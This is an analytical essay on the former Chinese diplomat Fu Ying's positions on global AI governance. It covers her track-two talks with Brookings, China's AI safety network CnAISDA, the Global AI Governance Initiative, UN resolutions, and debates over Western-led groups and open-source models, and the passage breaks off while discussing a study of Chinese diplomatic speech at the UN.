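# Fu Ying's views on global AI governance and the role of the United Nations

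## Who Fu Ying is and where she has spoken about AI

Fu Ying is a former Chinese diplomat who now writes and speaks about how countries should govern artificial intelligence. She was China's ambassador to the Philippines, Australia and the United Kingdom, then vice minister of foreign affairs. Later she chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. She is the founding chair of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a think tank at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

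International AI governance covers the rules, standards and institutions through which states try to manage a technology that crosses borders easily. No world body has general authority over AI. Governments deal with it at summits, in small groups of allies, in bilateral talks and at the United Nations, and they disagree about which of these should come first. Fu argues that all countries should take part in writing the rules. Her position is close to that of the Chinese government, which favours UN-centred governance, in which the United Nations, where every state has a seat, would be the main forum for international AI rules. She is not related in role to Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, who speaks on the same subject for the government.

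Fu Ying no longer has that authority. China-US Focus, an outlet that publishes her commentary, lists the Tsinghua chair as her only present post. But she is not quite a private commentator. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in the Carnegie Endowment study *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, explain that Chinese academics often advise the leadership and bring it policy ideas, while university research stays in line with national objectives. Fu's public statements seldom stray far from official policy and usually list the government's achievements. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing attended as Xi Jinping's special representative and gave China's speech, according to *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI. Fu spoke instead at a side event organised by a British think tank.

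### The talks with the Brookings Institution

Much of Fu's standing on AI comes from track-two dialogue, which means unofficial talks between experts and former officials from different countries. Because the participants cannot commit their governments to anything, they can test an idea or admit a worry without it becoming a negotiating position. They can then report what they learned to serving officials.

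CISS and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, began such talks on AI and international security in October 2019. In her essay *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, Fu writes that scholars on both sides gave first priority to governing AI-enabled weapons, above all autonomous ones. They worked on shared norms, such as building the laws of war into these weapons and forbidding their use against nuclear power plants and large dams.

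*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) records that the two institutions had held 14 rounds by June 2026. Over six years, each side had also published reports on the project's phases and three reports on terminology. Shared terminology matters because a Chinese and an American official who use "loss of control" for two different failures will struggle to agree on how to prevent either. The phrase was on the agenda of the 14th round, which more than 40 people attended in Munich on 11 and 12 February 2026. According to CISS (2026), they also discussed how to rank AI risks, how terrorists or other non-state groups might misuse the technology, and how AI could affect nuclear and biological security.

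Outsiders cannot easily judge how much such talks achieve. Sun Chenghao, a CISS fellow who contributed to the June 2026 volume, calls them a supplementary channel that keeps communication going and builds expert agreement that official talks can later draw on. Xiao and colleagues credit the talks with deeper mutual understanding, a modest claim that comes from one of the hosts.

Fu founded and chairs the institution that hosts the Chinese side of the dialogue, and she has explained the project to foreign readers. In 2020 she and John Allen, then the president of Brookings, wrote an essay for *Noema* on how China and the United States could reduce the risks from AI. But she is not among the five contributors to the June 2026 volume, and the CISS notice on the Munich round lists no participants. She may well have attended that round, since she was in the city that week for the Munich Security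 Conference. China Policy's *Fu Ying on the 2026 Munich Security Conference* summarises her reflections on the conference. On this evidence, she sponsors the dialogue and advocates for it publicly, while younger colleagues at the centre do much of the writing.

Her centre, CISS, runs a parallel series of dialogues with Europeans. It held four rounds in 2024 and 2025 with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation organisation. CISS's interim report, *中欧人工智能与国际安全二轨对话阶段性报告* (2026), describes a search for confidence-building measures that would keep military AI from accidentally escalating a conflict.

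### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In November 2023, during a summit at Bletchley Park in England, the British and American governments announced the first AI safety institutes, state bodies that test advanced models for dangerous capabilities. Other countries followed. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), was launched alongside the Paris summit in February 2025.

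CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions. Concordia AI lists eight founding members: Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, three state-backed laboratories and two think tanks with government ties. Singer and colleagues found in June 2025 that it had no apparent staff, research teams or budget of its own. The British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's website existed only in English, and it used Tsinghua's telephone number and address. Several members test models themselves, but the association's main job was to represent China in conversations abroad.

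When asked in Paris why China had no institute, Fu replied that a network lets everyone take part and share knowledge. In the Carnegie study, Singer and colleagues give a different explanation for the network. They write that groups in Beijing and Shanghai were apparently bidding to become the national institute during 2024, and conclude that a coalition spared the government from choosing one. The two explanations are compatible, but only the Carnegie study explains why the announcement took so long.

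The Carnegie study places Fu among four notable figures involved in building CnAISDA. The others are Andrew Yao, a computer scientist and China's only winner of the Turing Award; Xue Lan, a policy scholar who advises the State Council; and Zeng Yi, who works on AI ethics at the Academy of Sciences. The study also calls her the association's "public champion", because she told a Paris audience and the readers of a Hong Kong newspaper that CnAISDA was equivalent to other countries' institutes. The evidence that she promoted the association is solid, but there is less published evidence that she helped build it. The association's website does not mention her, and at the launch event Xue introduced the new body and Yao gave the keynote while Fu was speaking elsewhere in the city. Singer and colleagues conducted dozens of interviews, however, and may know more about her part than they could print.

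Fu describes CnAISDA as "established with government support". Singer and colleagues, writing for Carnegie, find this credible but cannot say which ministry gave the support, and Concordia AI noted in early 2025 that no government representative had yet publicly endorsed the association. Its English name puts safety before development, while the Chinese name reverses the order, a difference that Singer and colleagues suspect is deliberate. Fu calls it a network, which is the literal translation.

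The document that CnAISDA's members presented in Paris would make the United Nations the central platform for consultation on AI governance and give the safety institutes an active role beside it. Singer and colleagues see the association's existence as a sign that Beijing is willing to discuss the most advanced AI outside the UN, although it usually prefers to work through the UN. The Chinese experts closest to Fu were therefore asking for a strong UN role while joining a group that the UN does not run.

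Yao, from the same group, also started the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023 with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and two colleagues. Leading scientists sign joint warnings about advanced AI at these meetings. There have been five, from Oxford in 2023 to London in 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. The Carnegie study mentions Yao's and Xue's work in the dialogues, but its profile of Fu mentions only her centre's talks with American think tanks, so it does not show whether she took part.

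### Her statements on AI and their dates

Fu was working on AI governance by 2019, when, according to Singer and colleagues, she led the drafting of AI principles that included safety and human control. On 21 November that year, she discussed AI with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, at the New Economy Forum in Beijing. Her notes, which CISS published as Fu (2020), *傅莹在创新经济论坛上关于人工智能的发言*, give the forum's name, the date, the venue and the moderator, and her later essay is consistent with them. Her 2025 newspaper article mistakenly connects Kissinger and Schmidt's visit with the China Development Forum.

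Fu has since recalled telling Kissinger that people could keep AI under control if China and the United States worked together with the rest of humanity, but that if countries turned the technology on each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand." This line is not in the notes, although in them she asked whether the two countries would face the technology together or make enemies of each other. She may have said it in the discussion that followed, because her article presents it as a reply to a question from Kissinger. The wording also varies between accounts. Zhao, *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together*, a news report from Paris, has her saying that the two countries can "always" find a way to control the machine. The Chinese text from her centre, CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), says only that humanity ought to have a chance of doing so. It is safest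 to treat the line as her 2025 recollection of what she said in 2019.

The essay in *Noema* came the year after the Beijing forum. Fu made her next major group of statements in Paris in February 2025, but the sources disagree about the day. CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance at the Paris AI* (2025) gives Monday, 10 February. So does a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, published as CGTN's *Fu Ying says international cooperation only viable way to keep AI power* (2025), and Zhao also puts the panel on Monday. But the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* places it before the summit, which opened that Monday. TechUK's *AI Action Summit* (2025), a trade association's diary of the week, puts the host's event on the eve of the opening. Fu's panel therefore took place on Sunday, 9 February. The time difference may explain the confusion,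 since a Sunday evening in Paris is already Monday in Beijing.

She shared the stage with Bengio, who had just led the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey by 96 experts. The BBC described heated exchanges and quoted her teasing him about the report's length, about 400 pages in Chinese. Her centre described the discussion as lively and serious, with some humour. The centre compiled its account from the panel, a closed-door dinner and other conversations during the summit, so any given remark in it may not come from the panel. The account also omits some of her blunter remarks, including one the BBC reported, that the Chinese move faster "but it's full of problems".

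On 12 February, the *South China Morning Post* published her article, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (2025), in which she turns the Paris remarks into a first-person argument. It is the best short source for her views. The same day, she told French journalists that AI serves the common good and should not promote hegemony, according to China Daily's *Cooperation key to global AI development* (2025).

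Her longest statement, an essay on major-power responsibility, appeared in *Horizons*, the journal of the Center for International Relations and Sustainable Development. It is the most difficult to date because its web page gives no date and its references point to different years. It cites a Chinese AI safety framework and Xi's Global Governance Initiative, a proposal on international order in general, both from September 2025, so she cannot have finished it before then. But it also describes a May 2023 White House meeting with technology executives as happening "more recently", and it says the European Union is still working on an AI law that the EU adopted in 2024. All the references to events after 2023 are in the closing part, on China's own record. Fu most likely wrote the main part in 2023, as a review of a book on AI by Kissinger, Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher,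 and added to the end in late 2025.

In the essay, Fu complains that "the sitting U.S. administration" discourages technological cooperation with China and shows little willingness to discuss international AI governance. That meant Joe Biden's government in 2023 and Donald Trump's by late 2025. The passage is in the older part of the essay, so she was probably writing about Biden, and it is poor evidence of what she thinks of Trump. Her reflections on Munich in February 2026 don't settle the matter either, because they deal mainly with Europe's relations with Washington and Beijing and mention technological cooperation only in passing.

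### What UN bodies can decide

In Paris, Fu pointed to a resolution on AI capacity-building, which means helping countries gain the skills, computing power, data and institutions to use and govern AI themselves. China led the drafting, and the UN General Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus on 1 July 2024 with the support of more than 140 countries. All 193 member states have one vote each in the Assembly, but its resolutions on subjects like AI are recommendations and create no legal duty, even for governments that support them. The Security Council can make decisions that member states must carry out under the UN Charter, including sanctions. But it has only 15 members and its task is international peace and security, so it is unlikely to write general rules for AI. Any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a substantive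 decision, so the Council cannot bind either of the two leading AI powers against its will. UN members can also negotiate a treaty, but it would bind only the states that chose to join.

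## Her case for AI rules made by all countries

AI rules that bound every country would need the consent of nearly every government, unless the Security Council imposed them. Fu thinks countries should try to get that consent. She has never made the whole argument in one place, but its steps appear in speeches and articles from 2019 to 2025.

### Why national rules are not enough

In July 2019 Fu moderated a session on AI at the World Peace Forum, a security conference that Tsinghua University hosts in Beijing. She told the audience that AI's effects cross national borders, so countries should look for a way to govern it internationally "through dialogue and joint efforts", CISS reported.

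That December, Fu (2019) gave a fuller reason in *Understanding the AI Challenge to Humanity*. Researchers in different countries build on each other's work, and multinational companies are extending their AI platforms around the world. If governments wrote their rules without regard to one another, the same product could face contradictory demands in different markets. Fu concludes that countries need "compatible ethical norms and industrial rules", and that China should connect its efforts with those of other countries, especially the United States.

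This conclusion is modest, because countries could make their rules compatible by copying whatever Washington or Brussels adopts, without most of them helping to write any. Fu ends the article by asking for "common rules", a larger demand that the international character of AI research does not justify on its own. She also writes that China industrialised under rules that had developed over two centuries, and that it is now among the leaders in a new technology for the first time and increasingly aware of its "rule-making responsibilities". That supports including China in writing the rules, but not yet countries such as Ghana or Laos.

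She came closer to giving such a reason a year later, in her half of *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, a joint article for *Noema* (Fu and Allen, 2020). Fu says that other countries face the same dangers, which "cannot be solved by any one or two countries alone". She explains only briefly why not, observing that AI spreads easily and may reach hackers who would use it to endanger the public. If only China and the United States followed the rules, such people could work from somewhere else. This is the best support in her writing for bringing in every country. It is weaker if only a handful of states and groups could build or obtain a dangerous system, because an agreement among them would then remove most of the danger.

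Fu mentions another reason in passing. In her *Horizons* essay, she criticises Kissinger and his co-authors for relying on Western thought and history and paying little attention to how AI affects societies outside Europe and North America. Presumably, people who write rules without hearing from those societies will make the same mistake.

Zheng's news report *China-US relations* quotes Fu telling a forum at Tsinghua in December 2020, "I hope we can set up a very inclusive international governance committee". Its members would arrive at norms through joint discussion and research. The UN's development agency was the forum's supporting international organisation, according to UNDP (2020). But in the words that Zheng quotes, Fu did not attach the committee to the UN, say who would sit on it or say whether states would have to obey it.

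### Military AI and existing law

Most of Fu's half of the *Noema* article is about weapons. Some experts want to ban the development of all weapons that can identify and kill people autonomously, because they believe no machine should have that power over human life. Fu answers that governments will struggle to agree on a total ban, that any negotiations would take a long time, and that armies will almost certainly adopt AI anyway. She thinks it is "more viable" to hold AI weapons to existing international law.

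That law includes the UN Charter, which allows a state to use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Fu infers that a state defending itself must keep its response in proportion to the attack, though this rule comes from customary law rather than the Charter's text. She also relies on the laws of war, which require commanders to distinguish civilian from military targets and to avoid excessive harm to civilians.

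Fu doubts that current AI can meet these standards. Technical defects may make it hard for an attacker to limit the range of a strike. An enemy could contaminate the data a system learns from, causing it to give commanders false reconnaissance. Machines also lack intuition and a sense of responsibility, and can hardly tell whether an attack is necessary or proportionate. She therefore wants human commanders to keep the initiative.

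The Chinese participants in the talks with Brookings proposed grading weapons on five levels: semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. The labels resemble those that engineers use for self-driving cars. Fu hopes such a scale would help countries identify the human role in each kind of weapon. But adopting the scale wouldn't by itself ban any weapon, and she doesn't say at which level a weapon becomes unacceptable, which is the question that supporters of a ban most want to settle.

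Fu's case against a ban is entirely practical. She reports the moral objection to letting machines kill and doesn't dispute it, but she thinks a treaty is out of reach. A sceptic could say the same about AI rules made by all countries, since those will also be hard to agree on. Fu could reply that states have already accepted the UN Charter and the laws of war, so they don't need to negotiate them again. That reply works for weapons but doesn't help much with civilian AI, where there is far less existing law.

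Zhu Rongsheng and Su Shi (2023), in *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向*, a report for Fu's centre, describe a continuing split between people who want a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons and people who prefer agreed good practice. They accuse the United States, Europe and other developed countries of using such "soft rules" to gain an advantage. If they are right, Fu's preference for voluntary norms over a ban makes it more important that all countries help to draft them.

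### Geopolitics as a third level of risk

By 2025 Fu had added geopolitics to her account of AI risk. When someone in Paris asked her how the Chinese view AI risk, she said that most people think about it on two levels, according to CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Risks in application come from using AI in fields such as finance, healthcare and city management. Risks from the technology's development come from what AI may become, including artificial general intelligence, a still hypothetical system that could match people at most intellectual tasks. She added a third level of her own, geopolitical interference.

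She asked her listeners to imagine a chart of the 2020s. The line for technological innovation rises more and more steeply, while the line for relations between China and the United States falls. The two cross just when people most need to cooperate. In the Chinese text from CISS, the line for relations only fluctuates. American companies lead in research on the most advanced models, and China leads in applying AI widely in the real economy. Fu believes that combining these strengths would offer the best path to safe and responsible use, but that politics is preventing it.

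Geopolitical interference is better described as something that makes the other risks on this list worse. A trade restriction does not make a model malfunction or help a terrorist design a weapon, but it can stop people who have seen a failure from warning others, or encourage rivals to deploy systems against each other before they understand them. The idea matters to her case because it lets her argue that shutting China out of AI cooperation is dangerous as well as unfair, including for the countries that do it.

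Fu attributes the interference only to the United States, which weakens her argument. In her newspaper article, she blames "consistent US efforts to block China's technological progress" and mentions nothing that China has done to lower trust. She also doesn't consider that American officials might restrict technology because they too think they are reducing a danger, such as China's military use of AI.

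### What the Global AI Governance Initiative contains

To support her case, Fu most often cites the Global AI Governance Initiative, the Chinese government's October 2023 statement of principles for international AI rules. China (2025) reprinted it in Chinese and English in a submission to a UN commission on science and technology. The government introduces the initiative's 11 clauses as things it "would like to suggest", so no country takes on a legal duty by welcoming it.

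The government begins with human wellbeing and the use of AI against problems such as climate change. It then says that anyone supplying AI products or services to another country should respect that country's sovereignty and obey its laws. In the Chinese text, but not the English version, suppliers must also accept that country's legal jurisdiction. The government opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's internal affairs or "social systems". Under the next clause, on AI for good, countries should follow the relevant international law, keep terrorists and organised criminals from misusing AI, and act prudently with military AI.

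The clause on equality is the most political. The government says all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", and asks them to share knowledge and open-source technology. It objects when closed groups of states that make rules or control technology obstruct another country's AI development, and when monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" disrupt the AI supply chain. The clause names no country, but by then the United States had been restricting China's access to advanced chips for a year. In the Chinese text, the government condemns only "malicious" (恶意) obstruction, a word the English text omits. That qualifier lets a government defend its own restrictions as legitimate.

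On safety, the government proposes testing and assessing AI by level of risk and managing it in tiers. It wants developers to make their systems easier to explain and predict, and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The government does not say who would run the tests, which dangers they would cover or what would happen to a model that failed. Four shorter clauses deal with privacy, discrimination, ethics reviews and the use of AI to guard against AI risks.

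Under another clause, countries should reach agreement through wide participation, consensus and a gradual approach. Consensus protects small states from rules they dislike, but it lets one determined participant delay everyone. Fu said in 2019 that governments need to regulate AI as soon as companies apply it, and can't wait for society to reach a consensus first, as legislators traditionally do. She has not explained how a gradual process among nearly 200 states would keep up with companies' use of AI.

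The final clause says developing countries should have more representation in AI governance, equal rights and opportunities, and help in closing the gap with richer countries. It ends by stating the government's support for "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI". China backed these talks in 2023 without describing the institution's powers, membership or budget.

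### How Fu presents the Initiative abroad

In Paris, Fu mentioned two ideas from this text, that AI should be beneficial and that countries should test it for risk. She raised them while discussing the risks of AI's development and cited them, along with China's signing of the Bletchley summit declaration, as evidence that China takes future dangers seriously. She chose the same two ideas for her newspaper article, and they also appear in her centre's Chinese account, so she did not choose them only for foreign readers.

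Her selection suited a panel on the science of AI safety, and she covered some of the rest indirectly. When she complained that major countries are trying to "shut down collaborative platforms", she repeated the objection to closed groups without citing the clause. She also went straight from the Initiative to the UN resolution on capacity-building, which overlaps with the clause on developing countries. She did not mention the sovereignty clause, which may be the hardest to present to a Western audience because a government could use its phrase "social order" to justify censorship. She left out the proposed institution under the UN too, although it would have supported her case.

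Officials introduce the Initiative more grandly than Fu, who credited it simply to China when she spoke in Paris. In a September 2025 address to the Security Council, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu credited it to Xi Jinping and said that it charted the course for AI governance, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025).

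In *Horizons* she writes more like the officials. She describes China's record as "guided by" Xi's thought on diplomacy and mentions the Global AI Governance Initiative in a list, without discussing its contents. She gives more space to Xi's broader Global Governance Initiative of 2025, which has five principles: sovereign equality, the international rule of law, multilateralism, putting people at the centre and taking practical action. Fu calls AI governance a key part of this initiative. She writes that under it, countries should respect each other's development paths and "jointly formulate rules and standards".

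This passage is the closest she comes to saying outright that all countries should write the rules, and she presents the idea as Xi's. It also adds a premise that her 2019 argument lacked, that states are equal in law. If they are, a few of them have no right to make rules for the others, however compatible those rules might be. But the principle leaves open how states could turn legal equality into influence when two countries build most of the leading systems.

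### How far she supports the United Nations

Fu mentions the UN only briefly in these texts. In 2019 she recalled the secretary-general's warnings against splitting the world in two. In 2020 she cited the Charter's limits on the use of force, and in 2025 she cited the General Assembly's support for a resolution China had drafted. The *Horizons* essay contains nothing about the UN's role in AI. She never asks the UN in these texts to write AI rules or to host a body that would.

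The Chinese government has been much more direct, and its wording has grown stronger. The Shanghai Declaration, issued at a Chinese AI conference in July 2024, supports the UN as the "main channel" for AI governance. The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, also among the texts that China submitted, repeats the phrase and supports two new UN mechanisms, a scientific panel and a global dialogue. In May 2025, Ambassador Fu Cong promised that China would support the UN's "central role" (China Daily, 2025). Strongly pro-UN quotations attributed only to "Fu" may be his rather than Fu Ying's.

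Fu Ying praises the Shanghai Declaration and the Action Plan in *Horizons*, so she very probably agrees with UN-centred governance. But she supports it mostly by endorsing Chinese initiatives, and her speeches and articles contain no direct call for the UN to lead on AI. If she has made one, it is most likely in her Chinese-language academic writing from 2019 and 2020 on AI, international relations and security governance. *Some Thoughts and Analyses on How AI Will Impact International Relations* (2020), the first in a series of research reports from her centre, CISS, covers that subject, but the centre's listing gives no author and describes the topic only as AI's effect on the international order.

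### Whether she only restates official policy

A critic could say that all this is the government's position in a more agreeable voice, and much of the record supports that criticism. The end of the *Horizons* essay is close to a list of official documents, and even in 2020 Fu was citing Xi's proposal for a G20 meeting on AI and the foreign minister's initiative on data security. If the critic is right, her argument could still be correct, but her agreement with Beijing would not be independent evidence for Beijing's position.

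However, Fu was sometimes ahead of the government. She called for an inclusive international committee almost three years before the Global AI Governance Initiative proposed its own institution. *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨* (Zhu Rongsheng, 2021) records that China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, submitted a position paper on military AI to a UN weapons conference in December 2021. Fu's article on the subject had appeared a year earlier. Her lead on weapons was smaller than these dates suggest, because China had already told UN talks in 2018 that it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not their development. Fu's doubts about a ban on development were consistent with that position. It is also unclear from the dates whether officials took ideas from her or she was airing ideas they already had.

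Fu's third level of risk adds more clearly to the government's position. In the Global AI Governance Initiative, the government treats forming closed groups and breaking supply chains as violations of other countries' right to develop. Fu says the same conduct endangers everyone, which gives listeners in Washington a self-interested reason to care.

She has also criticised China, within limits. In 2019 she wrote that it should publish proper translations of its major documents and explain itself faster, because Americans had partly misread its 2017 AI plan as a bid for dominance. She said China wanted to be one of the world's centres of innovation, not the only one. Yet her own article illustrates this problem. In the Chinese text of her speech, the plan's goal for 2030 is to reach a world-leading level overall in AI theory, technology and applications. In her English notes, the goal is for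 China to move "to the forefront". The published English article omits that goal, and China hopes only to become "a major innovation center". An editor may have made the cut, but American readers got a milder description of the plan than the one in Chinese.

Fu has not publicly opposed any part of the Chinese government's policy on AI rules. She adds arguments to its position and sometimes admits a shortcoming.

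## Who should write the rules: Western-led groups and developing countries

Fu argues for including every country, and she also complains about exclusion. In her February 2025 newspaper article, she writes that "some major countries are attempting to shut down collaborative platforms". She doesn't name the platforms or the countries. But the only country she accuses in the article is the United States, for blocking China's technology, so she probably means the United States alone.

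Fu treats blocking a country's technology and writing rules without it as one problem. The two are different, since Washington could lift every restriction on chip exports to China and still draft AI rules with its allies alone, but her view has some merit. In *分化的南方* ("A Divided South"), Cai Cuihong and Guan Hang (2026), two scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, count American chip controls as governance in practice because they turn computing power and supply chains into sources of leverage.

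### Her articles on the G7 and multilateralism

Fu objected to rule-making by a few countries well before the Paris summit. In June 2021 the leaders of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) met and issued a communiqué. The following month Fu (2021), in *The Global Agenda Needs Partnership*, sorted its contents by how far the world agreed on them. She put digital technology standards among the problems that countries want to solve but disagree about how to solve. On these, she said, no "single country or even a group of countries" could cope alone. Her example was the G7's aim of vaccinating 60% of the world's people by 2022, which required Chinese vaccines. That is a good argument for including a large producer in rule-making, but a weaker one for including a country that makes neither vaccines nor AI models.

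Fu said China should join in the G7's agenda "as a responsible party". She praised the communiqué's global minimum tax rate because more than 130 countries, including China, had agreed to it. She apparently accepts that a few states may promote a rule if the others can decide for themselves whether to adopt it.

Chinese officials were harsher. During the summit, China warned the G7 that "small" groups of countries no longer decided the fate of the world, according to NDTV's *"Small" Groups Don't Rule The World* (2021). A month earlier Wang Yi, the foreign minister, had put the principle more bluntly than Fu, saying that international rules "must be written by all" and were not "a patent or a privilege of a few" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Let Us Unite and Put True Multilateralism into Practice*). Some Western observers also disliked the G7's approach. In *Build Back Better or Bring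 Back the Cold War*, written for the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group, Alissa Wang (2021) warned that the group's attitude to China could destabilise international cooperation altogether.

Fu explained her own principle most fully that May, in an article for European readers. *How China Views Multilateralism* (Fu, 2021) defines multilateralism as managing common affairs through consultation. She wrote that it opposes "exclusiveness and discrimination" and that countries should not base it on "a particular political system", presumably in answer to the idea that democracies should make rules together. She also asked countries to uphold the UN's "central role". This is a clearer endorsement of the UN than any in her writing on AI, but she was speaking of world affairs in general.

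Some of her examples weaken her argument. She cites the leagues led by Sparta and Athens in ancient Greece as early multilateral diplomacy, but these were rival alliances that went to war with each other. She left the leagues out of a shorter version for Chinese state media, *Upholder of multilateralism* (2021). In both versions she credits China with organising the six-country talks on North Korea's nuclear programme and hosting summits of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. These are not open to every country either, so she evidently does not object to small groups as such. She might say that they don't write rules for outsiders, but she has not made that distinction herself.

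### The United States and Europe

Fu mainly criticizes the United States rather than the West as a whole. In *All for one, one for all* (2020), she called American conduct during the pandemic "arrogant" and accused right-wing forces in the US of trying to dismantle global governance. The next year she described the European Union as "the most fruitful and sophisticated example of regional multilateralism" and wrote that China had learned a lot from it. In Paris in 2025, she told French journalists that disagreements with Europeans were "not the main thing", whereas the United States "insists on strategic competition with China", China Daily reported. But she added that the relationship with Europe would "lead nowhere" if criticism over human rights dominated it.

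Fu's mild treatment of the EU is hard to reconcile with her principle. The EU's AI law bans some uses of AI and imposes duties on companies that want to sell in Europe. Cai and Guan point out that governments elsewhere often copy such rules to keep access to the European market, although they had no vote on them. If Fu's objection were to a few countries making rules that others must live with, the EU would be an obvious target. Yet her *Horizons* essay mentions the law without complaint. The reason may be more diplomatic than theoretical. In 2021 she was urging Europeans not to take sides between Beijing and Washington, and criticizing their laws would not have helped her persuade them.

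She is equally relaxed about the 2023 Bletchley summit. The British government called it and chose which countries to invite, but Fu counts China's attendance and its signature on the declaration in China's favour. In practice, she seems to judge a Western-led group by whether China can take part.

### The July 2024 resolution

Fu criticizes Kissinger's book on AI for neglecting developing countries. To correct this, she proposes studying "diverse international perspectives" and articulating "China's own ideas and positions", but she does not discuss any thinkers or governments from Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

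Her better evidence of concern for developing countries is the resolution that China steered through the UN General Assembly in July 2024, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). The Assembly encourages richer countries to provide training, joint research, technical assistance and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", which leaves the owners of a technology free to refuse. It also asks governments to take account of many languages in training data, and supports developing countries' "effective, equitable and meaningful participation" in forums on AI governance.

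The resolution is narrower than a reader of Fu's article might think. It does not cover military AI, and the Assembly supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in development cooperation, not in writing AI rules. The Assembly also asked the secretary-general to report on the difficulties developing countries face, but "within existing resources", meaning without new money.

Razdan reports in *China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly* that the United States co-sponsored the resolution. Fu Cong, the Chinese ambassador, publicly thanked the Americans for their "positive role". Fu Ying mentions the 140 supporters but not that the United States was one of them, although US support bears directly on her complaint in the same article. The consensus is good evidence that Washington and Beijing can agree on helping poorer countries, but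 much weaker evidence that they could agree on limits to AI, because the resolution contains no binding limits.

In 2020, Fu listed ideas that "many countries" had proposed for reforming global governance, including admitting more players and giving all of them "an equal voice". She did not explain what an equal voice would mean for a country with no AI companies. In her statements on AI, she does not propose how to distribute seats or votes, or say who should pay for computing power and how much of it poorer countries should get.

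The Chinese government has gone further. In July 2026, while welcoming the new World AI Cooperation Organization, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. This averages about 1,000 places a year, shared among well over a hundred countries.

### The exchange with Bengio on open-source models

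Fu comes closest to a practical offer in her support for open-source AI, which people outside the company that made it can download, inspect and adapt. In Paris, the BBC reported, she argued that openness gives people "better opportunities to detect and solve problems" and that the big companies' secrecy "makes people nervous". She also said openness suits a Chinese belief in developing AI for people's benefit. In *Horizons* she credits open models with helping to restrain monopolies.

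Yoshua Bengio replied that criminals could misuse open models. He conceded that it was easier to spot safety problems in DeepSeek, a Chinese model, than in ChatGPT, whose code OpenAI keeps private. Fu accepted that openness carries risks.

Outsiders may well find a flaw sooner in an open model, but the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded, and a criminal can remove the safeguards from a copy. The danger depends on what the model can do, so openness is much easier to defend for a program that recognises crop diseases than for one that can break into hospital networks. Fu does not say whether companies should stop publishing models above some level of capability.

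Cai and Guan raise a different difficulty, which is that most models called open-source are open only in the sense that anyone can download their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The companies withhold the training data and many technical details, so a government can run and adapt such a model but can hardly audit it independently. This weakens Fu's claim about safety. A speaker at a United Nations event said in 2026 that "access is not the same as capability," and governments also need processors and engineers to run a model they have downloaded free.

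### The case for smaller groups

Defenders of smaller groups can argue that each additional government whose consent is needed can demand a weaker text in return. States that trust one another's courts and regulators can also share sensitive test results, or accept inspections, that they would refuse to a rival. In 2021 the research firm Rhodium Group, in *The Making of a G7 Summit*, contrasted the G7's "agility as a like-minded caucus" with the G20, which includes China and Russia. It thought the G7 had been most valuable where international arrangements were missing or unreliable, as they are for AI. In the 1980s, some G7 members reached the Plaza and Louvre accords on exchange rates without the others.

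G7 governments do keep some of their promises. The G7 Research Group cites evidence that when the leaders make more commitments on a subject, they usually comply with them better. This may only mean that governments promise most where they already intend to act.

The best evidence that like-minded states can agree on stricter rules comes from Europe. Besides the EU's law, the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states, adopted a treaty on AI and human rights in 2024 that countries elsewhere can also join. The UN General Assembly has produced nothing comparable. But shared values don't guarantee strict rules, as the G7's 2023 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI is voluntary.

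The argument also leads to two different memberships. A group of democracies would exclude China, which, with the United States, produces most of the world's notable AI models, while a group of leading developers would have to include China but could omit Italy. Rhodium's history of the G7 supports Fu, since the G20 overtook the G7 during the 2008 financial crisis, when governments recognised that they needed China and others to respond. Fu therefore has a strong case against excluding China from writing the rules for the most advanced AI, but it takes a further argument to show that developing countries such as Fiji must also help write them.

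### Whether broad wording serves China

Some critics suspect that China favours the widest forum because it would produce vague rules, which suit China. *Framing AI at the UN* (Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, 2026), a study from the University of Łódź in Poland, examined how Chinese diplomats speak about AI. The researchers collected 794 documents containing the diplomats' Chinese-language speeches at the UN in 2024 and 2025 and labelled passages by theme. Only 322 of the 8,451 labels were for AI. AI shared a passage with another theme 412 times. Of these overlaps, 40% were with development, 29% with governance, 13% with security and fewer than 2% with hegemony and the West.

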